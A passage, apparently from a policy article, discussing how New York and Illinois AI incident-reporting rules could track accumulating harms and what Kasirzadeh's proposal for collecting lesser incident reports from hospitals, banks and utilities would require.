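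The yearly summaries come closest to tracking a build-up of harms, since each state will combine the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office can add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and the Illinois bill gives its agency the same freedom, so either could look for common causes. But they will mostly receive reports of severe incidents from a few companies, so they will miss most smaller harms. Outside researchers can't combine the individual reports themselves, because those are exempt from public records laws.

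To follow Kasirzadeh's proposal, a state would have to collect reports of less serious incidents from the hospitals, banks and utilities that use AI, record which model was involved in each, and give an agency the power to act on patterns in those reports. Illinois has barred its local governments from regulating AI, so its cities cannot try such a scheme first.
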